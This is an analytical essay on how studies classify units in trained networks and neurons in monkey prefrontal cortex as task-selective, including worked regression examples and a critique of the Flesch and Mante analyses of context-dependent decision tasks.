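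The third unit is active throughout task B, but its constant response has zero variance, so it gets the same score as a unit that took no part in that task. This omission matters because the output may rely on the constant. The cue-only unit has no variance in either task, so it is excluded entirely. Yang and colleagues excluded units whose task variances summed to less than 0.001, and they note that this removes units selective purely for the rule. The score also does not distinguish relevant from irrelevant features. A unit that follows y under cue A and is silent under cue B scores 1, even though the network should ignore y under cue A.

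*Joint sparse coding and temporal dynamics support context reconfiguration* (2026) uses a context tuning index that would identify the cue-only unit as selective. The index compares how much a neuron's responses differ between stimuli from different contexts with how much they differ between stimuli from the same context. It also runs from −1 to 1, with values near 1 indicating strong context selectivity. The cue-only unit would score near 1 because its responses differ only between contexts. The first unit in the table would score lower because its responses also vary within task A, and that variation gives it a perfect fractional task variance.

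Counting units with a graded score still requires a cut-off, and some studies fix the number of units directly. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) ranks a language model's units by a t-value, which measures how strongly their activity differs between two task conditions, and selects the top k%. This is a sensible way to choose units for further tests, but it cannot measure how specialised the model is, because the researcher chooses the percentage in advance.

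### Clusters in networks trained on 20 tasks

With 20 tasks, each unit has 20 task variances. Yang and colleagues divided each unit's variances by its largest one and clustered units with similar profiles. They tried 2 to 30 clusters and kept the number that gave the best separation, about 15 in their example network.

Few of the clusters they describe belonged to a single task. One specialised in a family of tasks that require a response in the direction opposite to the stimulus. Two others specialised in deciding which of two stimuli was stronger, one for each input channel. Another was involved both in these decisions and in comparing stimuli separated by a delay. Yang and colleagues conclude that the units had specialised in processes that several tasks share. Whether a unit looks task-selective therefore depends on which two tasks are compared. The same unit could score near 1 when one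 of its tasks is compared with an unrelated task, and near 0 when that task is compared with another from the same family.

In the pair of tasks most like the blob task, the network must base each decision on one input channel and ignore the other. The scores for this pair had three peaks, one at each end for the units used in only one task and one around zero for the units shared by both. To label these groups for further study, Yang and colleagues took only units close to a peak.

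Such peaks might appear for reasons unrelated to individual units, so Yang and colleagues also scored the activity after multiplying it by a random rotation matrix. The rotation replaces each unit with a mixture of many units but preserves all the distances between population responses. The rotated activity gave a clearly different distribution of scores, so the peaks depend on how the activity lines up with single units, not only on the pattern across the population.

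They trained 256 networks with different settings to find out when clusters form, and the activation function mattered most. More than 80% of the networks with softplus or ReLU units had more than five clusters, while about 80% of those with tanh or rectified tanh units had only two, the minimum the method allowed. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) reports a similar contrast in networks trained on 11 tasks. In a comparison of two unrelated tasks, 74% of softplus units but only 30% of tanh units were specialised for one of the two.

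Whether units can output exactly zero does not explain this pattern. Softplus units never output zero, but their networks formed many clusters, while networks of rectified tanh units formed few, even though those units output zero for every negative input, as ReLU units do. Softplus and ReLU outputs both keep growing with the input, whereas the outputs of both kinds of tanh level off. Yang and colleagues did not determine the reason for the pattern.

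The training schedule also affected the scores. Most of these networks were trained on all the tasks mixed together. When Yang and colleagues instead trained networks on the tasks in sequence, with a method that protects the weights important for earlier tasks, most units scored near zero on the two context-dependent decisions, with only small peaks at the ends. Recordings from the frontal eye field of monkeys on a similar pair of tasks also gave one broad peak. Yang and colleagues took this as a sign that adult brains learn more like the sequentially trained networks.

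Noise may account for part of the resemblance, because it adds to the variance in both tasks and so pulls scores towards zero. If a neuron's true variances are 0.32 and 0, and noise adds 0.16 to each, its score falls from 1 to 0.5. Yang and colleagues merged the 36 stimulus conditions in each task into four so that each average covered more trials, which reduces this bias but does not remove it. They checked the remaining noise by shuffling the trials.

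### Templates and mutual information

Kononov, Pospelov and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of hybrid computational dynamics through reinforcement learning*, applied a finer version of the silence criterion to recurrent networks of 250 ReLU units. The networks received two streams of evidence, A and B, each of which could be positive or negative, and a cue that specified which stream to use. Kononov and colleagues covered the possible combinations of evidence with a grid of 44 by 44 points. At each point they kept the stimulus on until the network settled into a steady pattern, did this for both cues, and gave every unit one of four labels:

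- 0 if it was silent under both cues
- 1 if it was active only under cue A
- 2 if it was active only under cue B
- 3 if it was active under both

This gives 1,936 labels per unit instead of one. Each unit's grid was then compared with four templates, and the unit was assigned to the template with the smallest sum of squared differences. The templates describe units that are silent, active whatever the evidence, active only when the relevant evidence is positive, and active only when it is negative.

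A unit that is active when the relevant evidence is positive has label 3 if both streams are positive. If only A is positive, the unit is active under cue A alone and its label is 1. If only B is positive, its label is 2. Under the ordinary silence criterion, this unit is task-agnostic because it responds to some stimuli under each cue. But it follows the relevant stream in both tasks, so its response must depend on the cue. It would be grouped with the blob network's agnostic units, which behaved very differently, following the diagonal under either cue.

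Template matching can also miss units that work in only one task. None of the four templates describes such a unit, and the squared differences treat the labels as quantities, though they are only names. For example, a unit that responds to positive A evidence under cue A and is always silent under cue B has the label 1 on half the grid and 0 on the other half. Its average squared difference is 0.5 from the silent template and 2 from the positive-evidence template, so it would count as silent. The corresponding unit in task B has the label 2 on half the grid, which reverses the two differences, so it would count as a positive-evidence unit. Kononov and colleagues based the templates on groups that kept appearing in their trained networks, so one-task units may have been rare there, but the method would be a poor way to look for them in other networks.

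Kononov and colleagues checked the groups with mutual information, which measures how much a unit's activity reduces uncertainty about a task variable. If the relevant evidence is positive half the time, the uncertainty about its sign is one bit. A unit that is active only for positive evidence removes the whole bit, and a unit that responds identically to both signs removes none. The measure doesn't require activity to be exactly zero or to have a linear relationship with the variable. The researchers compared each unit's value with those from 10,000 time-shuffled versions of the data to see which were higher than expected by chance.

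The results agreed with the templates for the positive and negative groups. But the templates had missed that the units active under both cues, whatever the evidence, formed subgroups with opposite stimulus preferences. Because these units never fell silent, the information was in how strongly they responded. Group sizes also depended on the training method. Networks trained by reward had positive and negative groups of about equal size, while networks trained on correct answers usually had unequal ones, despite similar accuracy.

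## Classifying units by linear regression

The silence criterion counts a unit that is silent under one cue as selective even if it follows the irrelevant feature under the other. In 2022, Flesch and colleagues therefore had to examine pixel weights to find out what their selective units responded to. In 2023, they regressed each hidden unit's activity on the features of both tasks and counted as selective only the units that followed the relevant feature.

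### Four slopes and a rule

The model that Flesch and colleagues fitted to each unit has an intercept and four slopes:

activity = b0 + b1·(relevant, task 1) + b2·(irrelevant, task 1) + b3·(relevant, task 2) + b4·(irrelevant, task 2)

In task 1 (cue A), x is relevant, and in task 2 (cue B), y is relevant. Each predictor is the blob's x or y position on trials of its own task and zero on trials of the other. For a blob at x = 2, y = −1, the four predictors are 2, −1, 0 and 0 under cue A, and 0, 0, −1 and 2 under cue B.

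With all 50 conditions, the slopes are easy to work out by hand. Each predictor averages zero and no two of them are correlated, so we can calculate every slope separately. Multiply the predictor by the activity in each condition, add up the products, and divide by the sum of the predictor's squared values, which is 50. The intercept is the unit's average activity over all conditions. Four simple units give these slopes:

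| Activity, cue A | Activity, cue B | b1 | b2 | b3 | b4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x + 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| y + 2 | y + 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| x + y + 4 | x + y + 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x + y + 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Under the 2023 rule, a unit is task-selective if its activity scales with the relevant dimension of one task but not with the irrelevant one, and is zero in the other task. Only the unit in the top row qualifies. Flesch and colleagues state that their definition excludes units that are simply active in one task and not the other, such as the one in the bottom row. The rule requires silence plus a further condition, so it can never give a higher count than the silence criterion for the same network.

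Flesch and colleagues do not give a threshold below which a slope counts as zero. Slopes in a trained network are almost never exactly zero, so the count must depend on some cut-off. They also do not say whether they checked "zero for the other task" from the activities themselves or from b3 and b4. This matters because a unit can have zero slopes without being silent. The results section describes the selective units as "being active in the other task", which contradicts the methods section and is probably a slip for "inactive".

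### The counts

Flesch and colleagues trained 50 networks on each schedule. After training on mixed trials, 20% of the hidden units were task-selective, but none were after blocked training. The blocked networks applied the second task's rule to both tasks. A unit that follows y under both cues has the slopes in the second row of the table, so it fails the selectivity test.

The two schedules also used different learning rates, 0.2 for mixed trials and 0.03 for blocks. The lower rate probably doesn't explain the missing units, because networks with hand-set gates developed selective units for both tasks on the blocked schedule at an even lower rate, 0.01.

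The two criteria can also give very different counts in those gated networks. The gate weights of +1 and −1 are much larger than the initial random stimulus weights, so practically every unit is silent under one cue before training begins. The silence criterion would therefore classify nearly 100% of units in an untrained network as task-selective. The regression count rose only during training, because the regression criterion also requires the stimulus weights to line up with the relevant feature.

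The 20% figure is somewhat uncertain. The paper grew out of a chapter of Flesch's thesis, which gives 40% for the same schedule, learning rate and number of trials. The thesis plots the two tasks as separate curves, so 20% may be the share for each task and 40% the combined share, but neither text explains the difference.

The count after mixed training also fell as the cue signal became more sluggish. With random alternation, the signals for the current cue and the other cue differ by 1 − α on average, so the difference available for gating was only 0.05 at the largest lag Flesch and colleagues tested (α = 0.95).

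Blocked and mixed training differed most in networks with both a very sluggish cue and the Hebbian step, the combination that Flesch and colleagues used to model human learning. In these networks, 41.3% of the units were selective after blocked training, compared with at most 0.6% after mixed training, when 99.4% were task-agnostic.

It is unclear which runs produced these figures. The thesis gives the same two percentages and test statistics, but it lists different learning rates for the model and does not mention the cut to 200 trials per task that the paper introduced to match the human participants. The figures therefore probably come from longer training. This matters because Flesch and colleagues found far fewer selective units in a supplementary simulation with 200 trials per task than after full training, even though they had chosen the learning rates so that the networks would still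 reach top performance. Networks that perform equally well can therefore have very different numbers of selective units.

Flesch and colleagues also report that, after mixed training, the output weights from agnostic units were significantly larger than those from selective units. This comparison includes very few selective units. Only 0.6% of the 5,000 units in the 50 networks were selective, which is 30 units, so most networks must have lacked a selective unit for at least one of the tasks. Yet the tests have 49 degrees of freedom, the number for a comparison across all 50 networks. Networks without a selective unit must therefore have been given some value, and a value of zero would have favoured the reported result.

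### Comparing 20% with 60%

The 20% looks low beside the 2022 figure of up to about 60%, and the stricter rule could by itself produce a gap of that size or larger. Consider a network with four hidden units:

| Unit | Activity, cue A | Activity, cue B |
|---|---|---|
| a | x + y + 4 | 0 |
| b | x − y + 4 | 0 |
| c | 0 | x + y + 4 |
| d | 0 | y − x + 4 |

Half the sum of the four activities, minus 4, equals x under cue A and y under cue B, so the network solves both tasks perfectly. All four units are task-selective by the silence criterion, but none are by the 2023 rule, because each unit's activity also varies with the irrelevant feature. That feature's effect cancels only when the output adds the units together.

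Something similar may happen in trained networks. *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity* (2023) reports that context-dependent networks in the rich regime have one population active in each context, and that these populations can become selective, potentially to both inputs. Units tuned to the input that is irrelevant in their context would count as task-selective under the silence criterion but fail the regression rule.

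But both the rules and the networks differed. Flesch and colleagues describe the 2022 network as having to predict the value of the relevant feature, while the 2023 network had to accept or reject each blob. The 2023 network used a sigmoid to keep its output between 0 and 1, and its loss was the negative of that output multiplied by the reward for accepting, which ranged from −2 to 2.

This change affects how much of the irrelevant feature a network can keep. Suppose that, under cue A, the weighted sum of the hidden units is x + 0.4y. The irrelevant part is never larger than 0.8, so the sum has the right sign whenever x is not zero. The 2023 network would score 100%, since its accuracy measure leaves out the blobs on the boundary. In the 2022 network, the same sum would give an average squared error of 0.32, which further training would reduce by removing y. Training on rewards does less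 to remove the irrelevant feature, and units that retain some of it may fail the regression rule even if they are inactive under the other cue.

The starting weights may have differed too. The results section of the 2023 paper gives their standard deviation as 0.001, but the methods section gives a variance of 0.01, or a standard deviation of 0.1. Both values are small, but 0.001 is below the range that Flesch and colleagues tested in 2022, while 0.1 is within it. Measuring how much of the gap comes from the criterion would require applying both rules to the same trained networks, and the 2023 paper reports only the regression count.

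### Five constructed units

The five invented units below show what the four slopes can miss. Their responses are specified exactly, without noise, and all but one of the units are silent under cue B.

| Unit | Activity, cue A | Activity, cue B | b1 | b2 | b3 and b4 | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x + 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | max(0, x + y − 2) | 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0 | 35% |
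| 4 | x + 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 5 | 1 if x = 0, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Unit 1 is the ideal task-selective unit. The model gets its slopes right but explains only half its variance. The unit averages 2 under cue A and 0 under cue B, but the model fits a single intercept of 1 for both tasks. The fitted activity is therefore x + 1 under cue A and 1 under cue B, which is off by 1 in all 50 conditions. Adding a term for the cue removes this error.

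Unit 4 has the same four slopes as unit 1, and the model fits it perfectly. A researcher who checked only the slopes would pass both units, although unit 4 is active for every blob under both cues. Breaking the tie by variance explained would favour unit 4.

A unit can respond under a cue and still have zero slopes. The slopes b3 and b4 describe how activity changes with position under cue B, so both are zero for a unit with a constant activity of 3, just as they are for a silent unit. Units 2 and 5 likewise respond under cue A but have zero slopes there.

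Unit 4 could not arise in the blob network, because the stimulus drive is the same under both cues. A unit that rises with x under cue A therefore also rises with x under cue B, except where the ReLU sets it to zero. This constraint does not hold in a second hidden layer. If a unit in that layer adds 1 to the output of unit 1, its activity is x + 3 under cue A and 1 under cue B, and it too passes a test based only on slopes. Flesch and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers on the tree images, so such a unit is plausible.

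Whether rejecting units 2 and 3 is a mistake depends on what the count is for. Unit 2 carries information about the cue and none about the blob. The silence criterion accepted it, which looked like a weakness of that criterion, so rejecting it here may be an advantage. Unit 3 responds to only three of the 25 blobs, those nearest one corner, with activities of 1, 1 and 2. The products of x and activity add up to 7, which gives a slope of 7/50 = 0.14, and the slope for y is the same. The unit's activity varies with both features, and the rule is designed to exclude such units. But someone counting the units dedicated to one task would want to include it.

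Rejecting unit 5 is harder to justify. It depends only on x, the relevant feature, and is silent under cue B. It fails the test only because its activity rises and then falls as the blob moves to the right, so the rise and fall cancel in the linear fit. A hidden unit could produce this non-monotonic response with positive weights on the middle column of pixels and negative weights on either side.

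The result also depends on where the peak lies. If unit 5 responded at x = 1 instead of x = 0, its slope would be 0.1, which is 2.4 times its standard error and enough to pass a test at the 5% level. At x = 2 the slope would be 0.2, or 6 times its standard error. If a layer had equal numbers of such units for all five positions, a significance test would detect only four-fifths of them, although all are equally selective. A unit that peaks in the middle is of little use to a network that must report x itself, so the test probably misses few units in the blob task. It would miss more for features such as the direction of moving dots, where neurons often have a preferred value.

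### What the missing cue term does to the slopes

In the blob task, leaving the cue out of the regression inflates the residuals. It does not bias the slopes, because every predictor averages zero under each cue. If a unit has activity m + bx under cue A and zero under cue B, the fitted constant is m/2 under both cues, so each condition has an error of m/2. The ratio of the slope to its standard error is then 13.4·b/m, so the slope passes a 5% test only if b is at least 15% of m.

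A unit with activity 2 + 0.2x under cue A and zero under cue B meets every part of the 2023 definition. Its slope is exactly 0.2 and there is no noise, but the ratio is 1.3, so a significance test would reject the unit. The test treats the difference between the cues as random variation in the unit's activity.

Even the slopes are wrong if we number the positions from 1 to 5 instead of −2 to 2. Each predictor then averages 3 on the trials of its own task and zero on the others, so it partly encodes the cue, which the model omits. Unit 2, whose activity does not depend on position, gets slopes of 0.075 for both features under cue A and −0.075 for both under cue B. All four slopes are 3.6 standard errors from zero, and the model explains 90% of the variance. A reader who saw only this output would conclude that the unit responded to both features in both tasks. Adding a cue term to the model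 returns all four slopes to zero under either numbering.

### Repairs and their costs

Several changes to the model would help, though none handles all five units without drawbacks. The table gives the percentage of variance that each version explains. The last column shows how easily each version fits noise, measured as the average percentage it would explain if a unit's 50 activities were random numbers.

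| Model | Coefficients | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Unit 5 | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four slopes | 5 | 50 | 0 | 35 | 100 | 0 | 8 |
| Four slopes and cue | 6 | 100 | 100 | 40 | 100 | 11 | 10 |
| Four slopes, cue and products x·y | 8 | 100 | 100 | 65 | 100 | 11 | 14 |
| Cue and a separate value for each position | 18 | 100 | 100 | 54 | 100 | 100 | 35 |

Adding a cue term to the regression makes it possible to distinguish unit 1 from unit 4. The term is +1 under cue A and −1 under cue B, and its coefficient is b5. In the balanced blob task, b0 − b5 is then the unit's average activity under cue B. Because a ReLU unit's activity is never negative, an average of zero means the unit is silent for every blob under that cue. The average is 0 for unit 1 (b0 = 1, b5 = 1) and 3 for unit 4 (b0 = 3, b5 = 0).

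This requires one extra coefficient in the blob network. It requires more for a neuron, because neurons fire even without a relevant stimulus, so a zero average is the wrong standard. The researcher has to measure the neuron's resting activity separately and decide how close to it counts as silent.

Adding a cue term to the regression does not reveal that a unit follows a stimulus in only one task unless the model also has separate slopes for the two tasks. *Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks* (2017) regresses each unit's activity on the strengths of two stimuli, the network's output and a context variable with the values +1 and −1. Each stimulus has one slope, shared by both contexts. If we fit unit 1 with shared slopes for x and y plus a cue term, x gets a slope of 0.5, the average of 1 under cue A and 0 under cue B, so the fit does not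 show that the unit follows x only under cue A. The paper used its regression for a different purpose, to combine the coefficients of all units into a direction of population activity for each variable.

The four slopes allow the effect of a feature to depend on the cue, but without an interaction term the regression misses that the effect of one feature can also depend on the other. Consider a unit with activity 6 + x + x·y under cue A and zero under cue B. Its slopes are b1 = 1 and b2 = 0, so it fully passes the 2023 rule, even though y has a large effect on it. As the blob moves from the lowest to the highest position, the activity rises from 4 to 12 at x = 2 and falls from 8 to 0 at x = −2. The slope b2 is zero because it measures the average effect of y, and these opposite effects cancel.

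Adding a product term x·y for each task to the regression would expose this unit. Such responses may also be common among units that fail the rule, since Flesch and colleagues described the task-agnostic units in their 2022 networks as coding for an interaction between features. But a product is only one kind of interaction. For unit 3, whose response has a sharp bend, adding the product term raises the variance explained from 40% to only 65%.

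The number of products also grows quickly with the number of features. Two features need one product per task, but the seven features in Johnston and Fusi's networks would need 21 per context for pairs alone. The classification rule must cover these added products, so the researcher must decide how large an interaction a selective unit may have.

The model can also treat the features as categorical, with a separate value for each of a feature's five positions instead of a slope. It can then fit activity that rises, falls or peaks in the middle, so it fits unit 5 perfectly. It still cannot fit unit 3 perfectly, because it adds a contribution from x to a contribution from y, and no such sum can give a response confined to one corner.

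The categorical model needs 18 coefficients instead of 5. With 50 noisy measurements, it would on average explain 35% of the variance of a unit that responded to nothing. The categories also discard the order of the positions, so the model no longer shows whether a unit's response scales with a feature or only differs at some of its values. Each position must also occur often enough to estimate the unit's response there. This is easy on a grid of five positions, but a continuous feature has to be divided into bins, and the result may depend on their boundaries.

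Mutual information offers the same freedom without a regression. *An image-computable model of speeded decision-making* (2024) measures it between each unit's activity and the direction of a target in networks that have to ignore the direction of distracting neighbours. Among the constructed units under cue A, unit 1 carries 2.32 bits about x, which identifies the position exactly, and unit 5 carries 0.72 bits, because it reveals only whether the blob is in the middle. Unit 4 would still look like unit 1, with 2.32 bits under cue A and none under cue B. Mutual information therefore doesn't detect constant responses, and neither does the fractional task variance that Saha and colleagues use to assign units to tasks.

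In cross-validated model comparison, a researcher compares several complete descriptions of a unit instead of testing coefficients one by one. One description might be "follows x under cue A, silent under cue B", and others might add y, an interaction or a constant response under cue B. The researcher fits each description to part of the data and keeps the one that best predicts the rest. Extra coefficients give a description no automatic advantage, because a model that has fitted noise predicts new data badly.

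The researcher has to hold out whole conditions rather than repeated trials. The blob network gives the same activity every time it receives the same blob and cue, so holding out repeated trials would not penalise a complicated model. The categorical model passes this test for unit 5, because the four remaining blobs in the middle column still determine the value for x = 0. For unit 3, holding out the corner blob removes the strongest of only three responses, and the models have to extrapolate from the other two. A grid of 25 blobs allows only limited comparisons of this kind.

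The comparison can also only pick the best description on the list. If no description on the list includes an interaction, a unit with activity 6 + x + x·y may be classified as "follows x" because nothing on the list fits better. The researcher therefore has to check how well the chosen description predicts the unit's activity.

A direct check avoids most of these difficulties in the blob network. All 50 activities are available without noise, so we can see whether a unit is silent for every blob under cue B, and whether its activity under cue A changes with x but not with y. This check accepts units 1 and 5 and rejects the others, including the one with the hidden interaction. It still needs a tolerance, because training rarely removes the irrelevant feature completely.

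Such a check is not possible with neurons, and the choice of predictors can matter a great deal for them. *Are task representations gated in macaque prefrontal cortex?* (2023) points out that two analyses with conflicting conclusions about the same monkey recordings had used different task variables.

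## Correlated task variables and the monkey prefrontal data

*Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex* (Mante, Sussillo and colleagues, 2013) reports the disputed recordings, made while two macaques, A and F, performed a task much like the blob task. Each monkey watched a patch of moving red and green dots between two targets, one red and one green. In the motion task, it had to look at the target on the side most of the dots were moving towards. In the colour task, it had to look at the target matching the colour of most of the dots. The shape and colour of the fixation point showed which task applied. Motion and colour varied independently, and each took six values, from strong evidence one way to strong evidence the other.

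The electrodes were in and around the frontal eye field, a prefrontal area that helps choose and produce saccades, the rapid eye movements the monkeys used to answer. The data consist of 388 recordings of single neurons and 1,014 in which an electrode picked up several neurons at once. Most came from separate sessions, so researchers had to combine them into a "population" afterwards.

Mante and colleagues regressed each unit's firing on the monkey's choice, the motion, the colour and the context. Rather than sort the units into classes, they used the coefficients of all the units to define one direction of population activity for each variable. Strong motion that the monkey had to ignore pushed the activity further along the motion direction than relevant motion of medium strength did, yet only the relevant motion had much effect on the choice. Motion and colour both moved the activity somewhat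 less when they were irrelevant, but the reduction was too small to explain how well the monkeys ignored them. Mante and colleagues concluded that irrelevant evidence reaches the prefrontal cortex largely intact, and that the circuit there selects the relevant evidence while it forms the decision.

### The 65% result

In 2022, Flesch and colleagues reanalysed the recordings and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They averaged each unit's activity from 300 to 600 milliseconds after the dots appeared and fitted the four-slope regression, with colour and motion in place of x and y. After correcting for the number of tests, they classed a unit as task-selective if it had a significant slope only for colour in the colour task or only for motion in the motion task. About 65% of the responsive units qualified, with a strong bias towards the colour task.

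The 65% figure describes only monkey A, and it is a share of the units that responded significantly, not of all the units recorded. In monkey F, the neurons responded only very weakly to motion, even when motion decided the answer, and a model that followed colour in both tasks best fitted the population activity. Flesch and colleagues therefore concentrated on monkey A.

Flesch and colleagues also measured how much the population's activity differed between each pair of the 72 conditions (six motion values, six colour values and two tasks). In monkey A, these dissimilarities best fitted a model that keeps only the relevant feature in each task. They call the shrinking of the irrelevant feature "compression". A classifier decoded the relevant feature reliably, but its decoding of the irrelevant one narrowly missed significance (p = 0.064), which is weak evidence that the irrelevant information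 was absent.

### Two ways to describe the same trial

*Are task representations gated in macaque prefrontal cortex?* (2023), a joint note by members of both groups, attributes the disagreement partly to a difference in how the groups coded colour. The red and green targets swapped sides at random from trial to trial. Flesch and colleagues coded whether the dots were red or green, while Mante and colleagues coded which target the colour pointed to.

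| Dots | Side of red target | Correct saccade in colour task | Flesch coding | Mante coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Left | Left | Red | Left |
| Red | Right | Right | Red | Right |
| Green | Left | Right | Green | Right |
| Green | Right | Left | Green | Left |

The Flesch coding fits the idea that the brain first decides that the dots are red and then finds the red target. The Mante coding fits the idea that the brain converts the colour into evidence for left or right and accumulates that evidence. If a neuron fires for red dots regardless of where the red target is, it has a colour slope in the Flesch coding but none in the Mante coding, because the red target is on the left only half the time. The reverse is true of a neuron that fires whenever the colour indicates left.

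Both groups coded motion in the same way, but motion was correlated with the saccade in the motion task because rightward motion always called for a saccade to the same side. The color of the dots did not predict the saccade in either task. Many neurons in the frontal eye field fire according to the upcoming saccade, and Mante and colleagues found that this was the dominant signal. A regression that leaves out the saccade can attribute that signal to motion.

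### A neuron that encodes only the eye movement

A hypothetical neuron fires 14 times a second before a rightward saccade and 6 times a second before a leftward one, whatever the dots look like. The six values of each feature are numbered from −3 to 3, skipping zero, and positive values of motion are rightward. If the monkey makes no mistakes, the neuron's average firing rates are as follows.

| Predictor | −3 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Slope |
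|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion, motion task | 6 | 6 | 6 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 1.71 |
| Colour, motion task | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Motion, colour task | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Colour, colour task | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Three of the slopes are zero because leftward and rightward saccades are equally common at each value of the predictor. The only nonzero slope is for motion in the motion task, so the regression test classifies the neuron as task-selective. But the neuron does not respond to motion, and it signals saccades equally well in both tasks.

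The monkey's mistakes can make the imitation even closer. If the monkey is right on 65% of trials with weak motion, 80% with medium motion and 95% with strong motion, the average rates in the motion task become 6.4, 7.6, 8.8, 11.2, 12.4 and 13.6. These lie exactly on a straight line with a slope of 1.2, so the neuron appears to track the strength of the motion.

The same saccade neuron can make the population appear to compress motion when it is irrelevant. Suppose a second neuron's firing rises by 1 for each step of motion in both tasks, so that its activity changes by 6 between the two extremes of motion. In the motion task the saccade neuron's average also changes, by 7.2, so the distance between the two population responses is √(6² + 7.2²), or about 9.4. In the colour task only the second neuron's average changes, so the distance is 6. The motion signal therefore appears to shrink by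 more than a third when motion becomes irrelevant, although the neuron that encodes motion responds identically in both tasks.

The joint note makes this argument about the population dissimilarities and concludes that the monkey data are consistent with largely uncompressed inputs. It reports that simulations with uncompressed inputs reproduced the results that Flesch and colleagues had taken as evidence of compression. But it does not show the simulations, and its written argument explains only why motion would look compressed. Readers therefore cannot check how the simulations account for colour in the motion task.

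### What the confound means for the 65%

The note's argument is about dissimilarities, and it does not discuss the 65% count. Applying the argument to single units is an inference, though the invented neuron shows that the regression criterion has the same weakness.

The confound probably did not produce most of the 65%, because it creates false motion units and the reported bias was towards colour. When the target sides are balanced, a saccade signal cannot produce a slope for red against green in the colour task. If saccade neurons were as common as the note suggests, the regression should have labelled many of them as motion units. The note does not explain why so few motion units were found.

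We also can't correct the count by subtracting the motion units. A neuron whose firing varies with colour in the colour task and with the saccade in both tasks would have significant coefficients for both colour and motion. Flesch and colleagues define such a unit as task-agnostic, so the confound may also have removed genuine colour units from the count. Without a new regression, we can't tell whether the corrected figure would be higher or lower than 65%.

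The time window makes the problem worse. Aoi, Mante and Pillow (2020), in *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multi-dimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making*, could decode the monkey's choice from the same recordings with over 95% accuracy by 300 to 350 milliseconds after the dots appeared. Flesch and colleagues' window begins then, so they averaged activity from a period when the saccade signal was already strong.

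Flesch and colleagues had noticed that the population encoded both features early in the trial and became task-specific only later. Their recurrent gating network behaves the same way. A growing saccade signal would also make relevant motion look stronger over time, so the change does not by itself favour gating.

### Why the human imaging result is unaffected

In the brain-imaging experiment, Flesch and colleagues randomly assigned "plant" and "don't plant" to the left and right buttons on every trial, so neither the leaves nor the branches of a tree predicted which button the participant would press. A brain region that responded only to the right button would have the same average activity for every tree in both gardens, so all its slopes would be zero.

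Randomizing the response buttons does not break the link between a tree and the decision to plant it. If leafy trees grow well in one garden and trees with many branches grow well in the other, a region that represents the choice to plant or not will track the relevant feature in both. Flesch and colleagues tested for this with a separate model in which the two tasks share one scale of how worthwhile a tree is to plant. They found no support for it in the prefrontal and parietal regions they examined. The best-fitting model there kept the relevant features of the two tasks on separate axes.

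The human result still supports compression, but it cannot confirm the monkey count. Each measurement pools the activity of a cube of tissue about 3.5 millimetres wide, so it does not show what share of the neurons are selective. The joint note also leaves open whether the difference between the human and monkey results comes from the recording method, the stimuli, the species or the brain area.

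### Separating motion from the saccade

Counterbalancing is the cleanest remedy, but researchers have to build it into the experiment. Mante and colleagues could have marked the targets with arrows that swapped sides at random, so that rightward motion called for a leftward saccade half the time. But this might also have changed what the neurons did. Flesch and colleagues point out that representing the decision as a movement has no real benefit when the response varies from trial to trial. The results of a counterbalanced task may therefore be clear but reflect a different strategy from the one the monkeys used in the original task.

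For existing data, the obvious fix is to add the saccade to the regression as a fifth predictor. This works for the invented neuron, whose saccade coefficient becomes 4 and whose motion slope drops to zero. But the analysis has to use single trials, or averages taken separately for leftward and rightward saccades. Averaging over all trials with the same dots would cancel the saccade signal in the colour task, where the regression can best distinguish it from motion.

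The regression with a saccade term also assumes that a saccade has the same effect on a neuron in both tasks. Suppose a neuron signals the saccade only in the motion task and fires at a constant rate in the colour task. With equal numbers of correct trials in each task, this regression still gives the neuron a motion slope of 1.5, not much below the 1.71 it would get without the saccade term.

We could instead estimate the saccade's effect separately in each task. On correct motion trials, however, the numbered motion values have a correlation of 0.93 with the saccade. Including both makes the standard error of the motion slope about 2.6 times as large for the same amount of noise, and we would need seven times as many trials to compensate. Even then, we couldn't distinguish a neuron that signals "rightward motion" only in the motion task from one that signals "rightward saccade" only in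 the motion task, because they behave identically on every correct trial.

Error trials reduce the correlation between motion and saccade direction, because on them the monkey looks in the direction opposite to the motion. With the error rates assumed above, the correlation falls to 0.65, and the standard error is only about 1.3 times what it would be if the two variables were uncorrelated. But the monkey may have made the error because it misperceived the dots. In monkey A, Aoi and colleagues found that the stimulus decoded on error trials had the opposite sign to the one on the screen, though only the weakest stimuli produced enough errors to examine. On such trials, the activity of a neuron that encodes perceived motion would still match the saccade, and the regression would wrongly attribute that activity to the saccade.

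Mante and colleagues included choice as a predictor and then made the directions for the different variables orthogonal (at right angles to one another). In the compression example, leaving the saccade out of the regression gives the two neurons motion slopes of 1.2 and 1, so the motion direction is (1.2, 1). The choice direction is (1, 0), because only the first neuron signals the saccade. Removing the part of the motion direction that lies along the choice direction leaves (0, 1), the direction of the second neuron, which is the one that actually encodes motion.

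Orthogonalising also removes genuine signals that lie along the choice direction. If the first neuron had also responded to motion, orthogonalising would have removed that part of its response. This was a problem in monkey F, where the units' colour and choice coefficients were strongly correlated. After Mante and colleagues made the directions orthogonal, the colour direction explained little of the variance, and they could neither accept nor reject early filtering of colour in that animal. The method also produces directions for the whole population rather than labels for single neurons, so it cannot directly correct the 65% figure.

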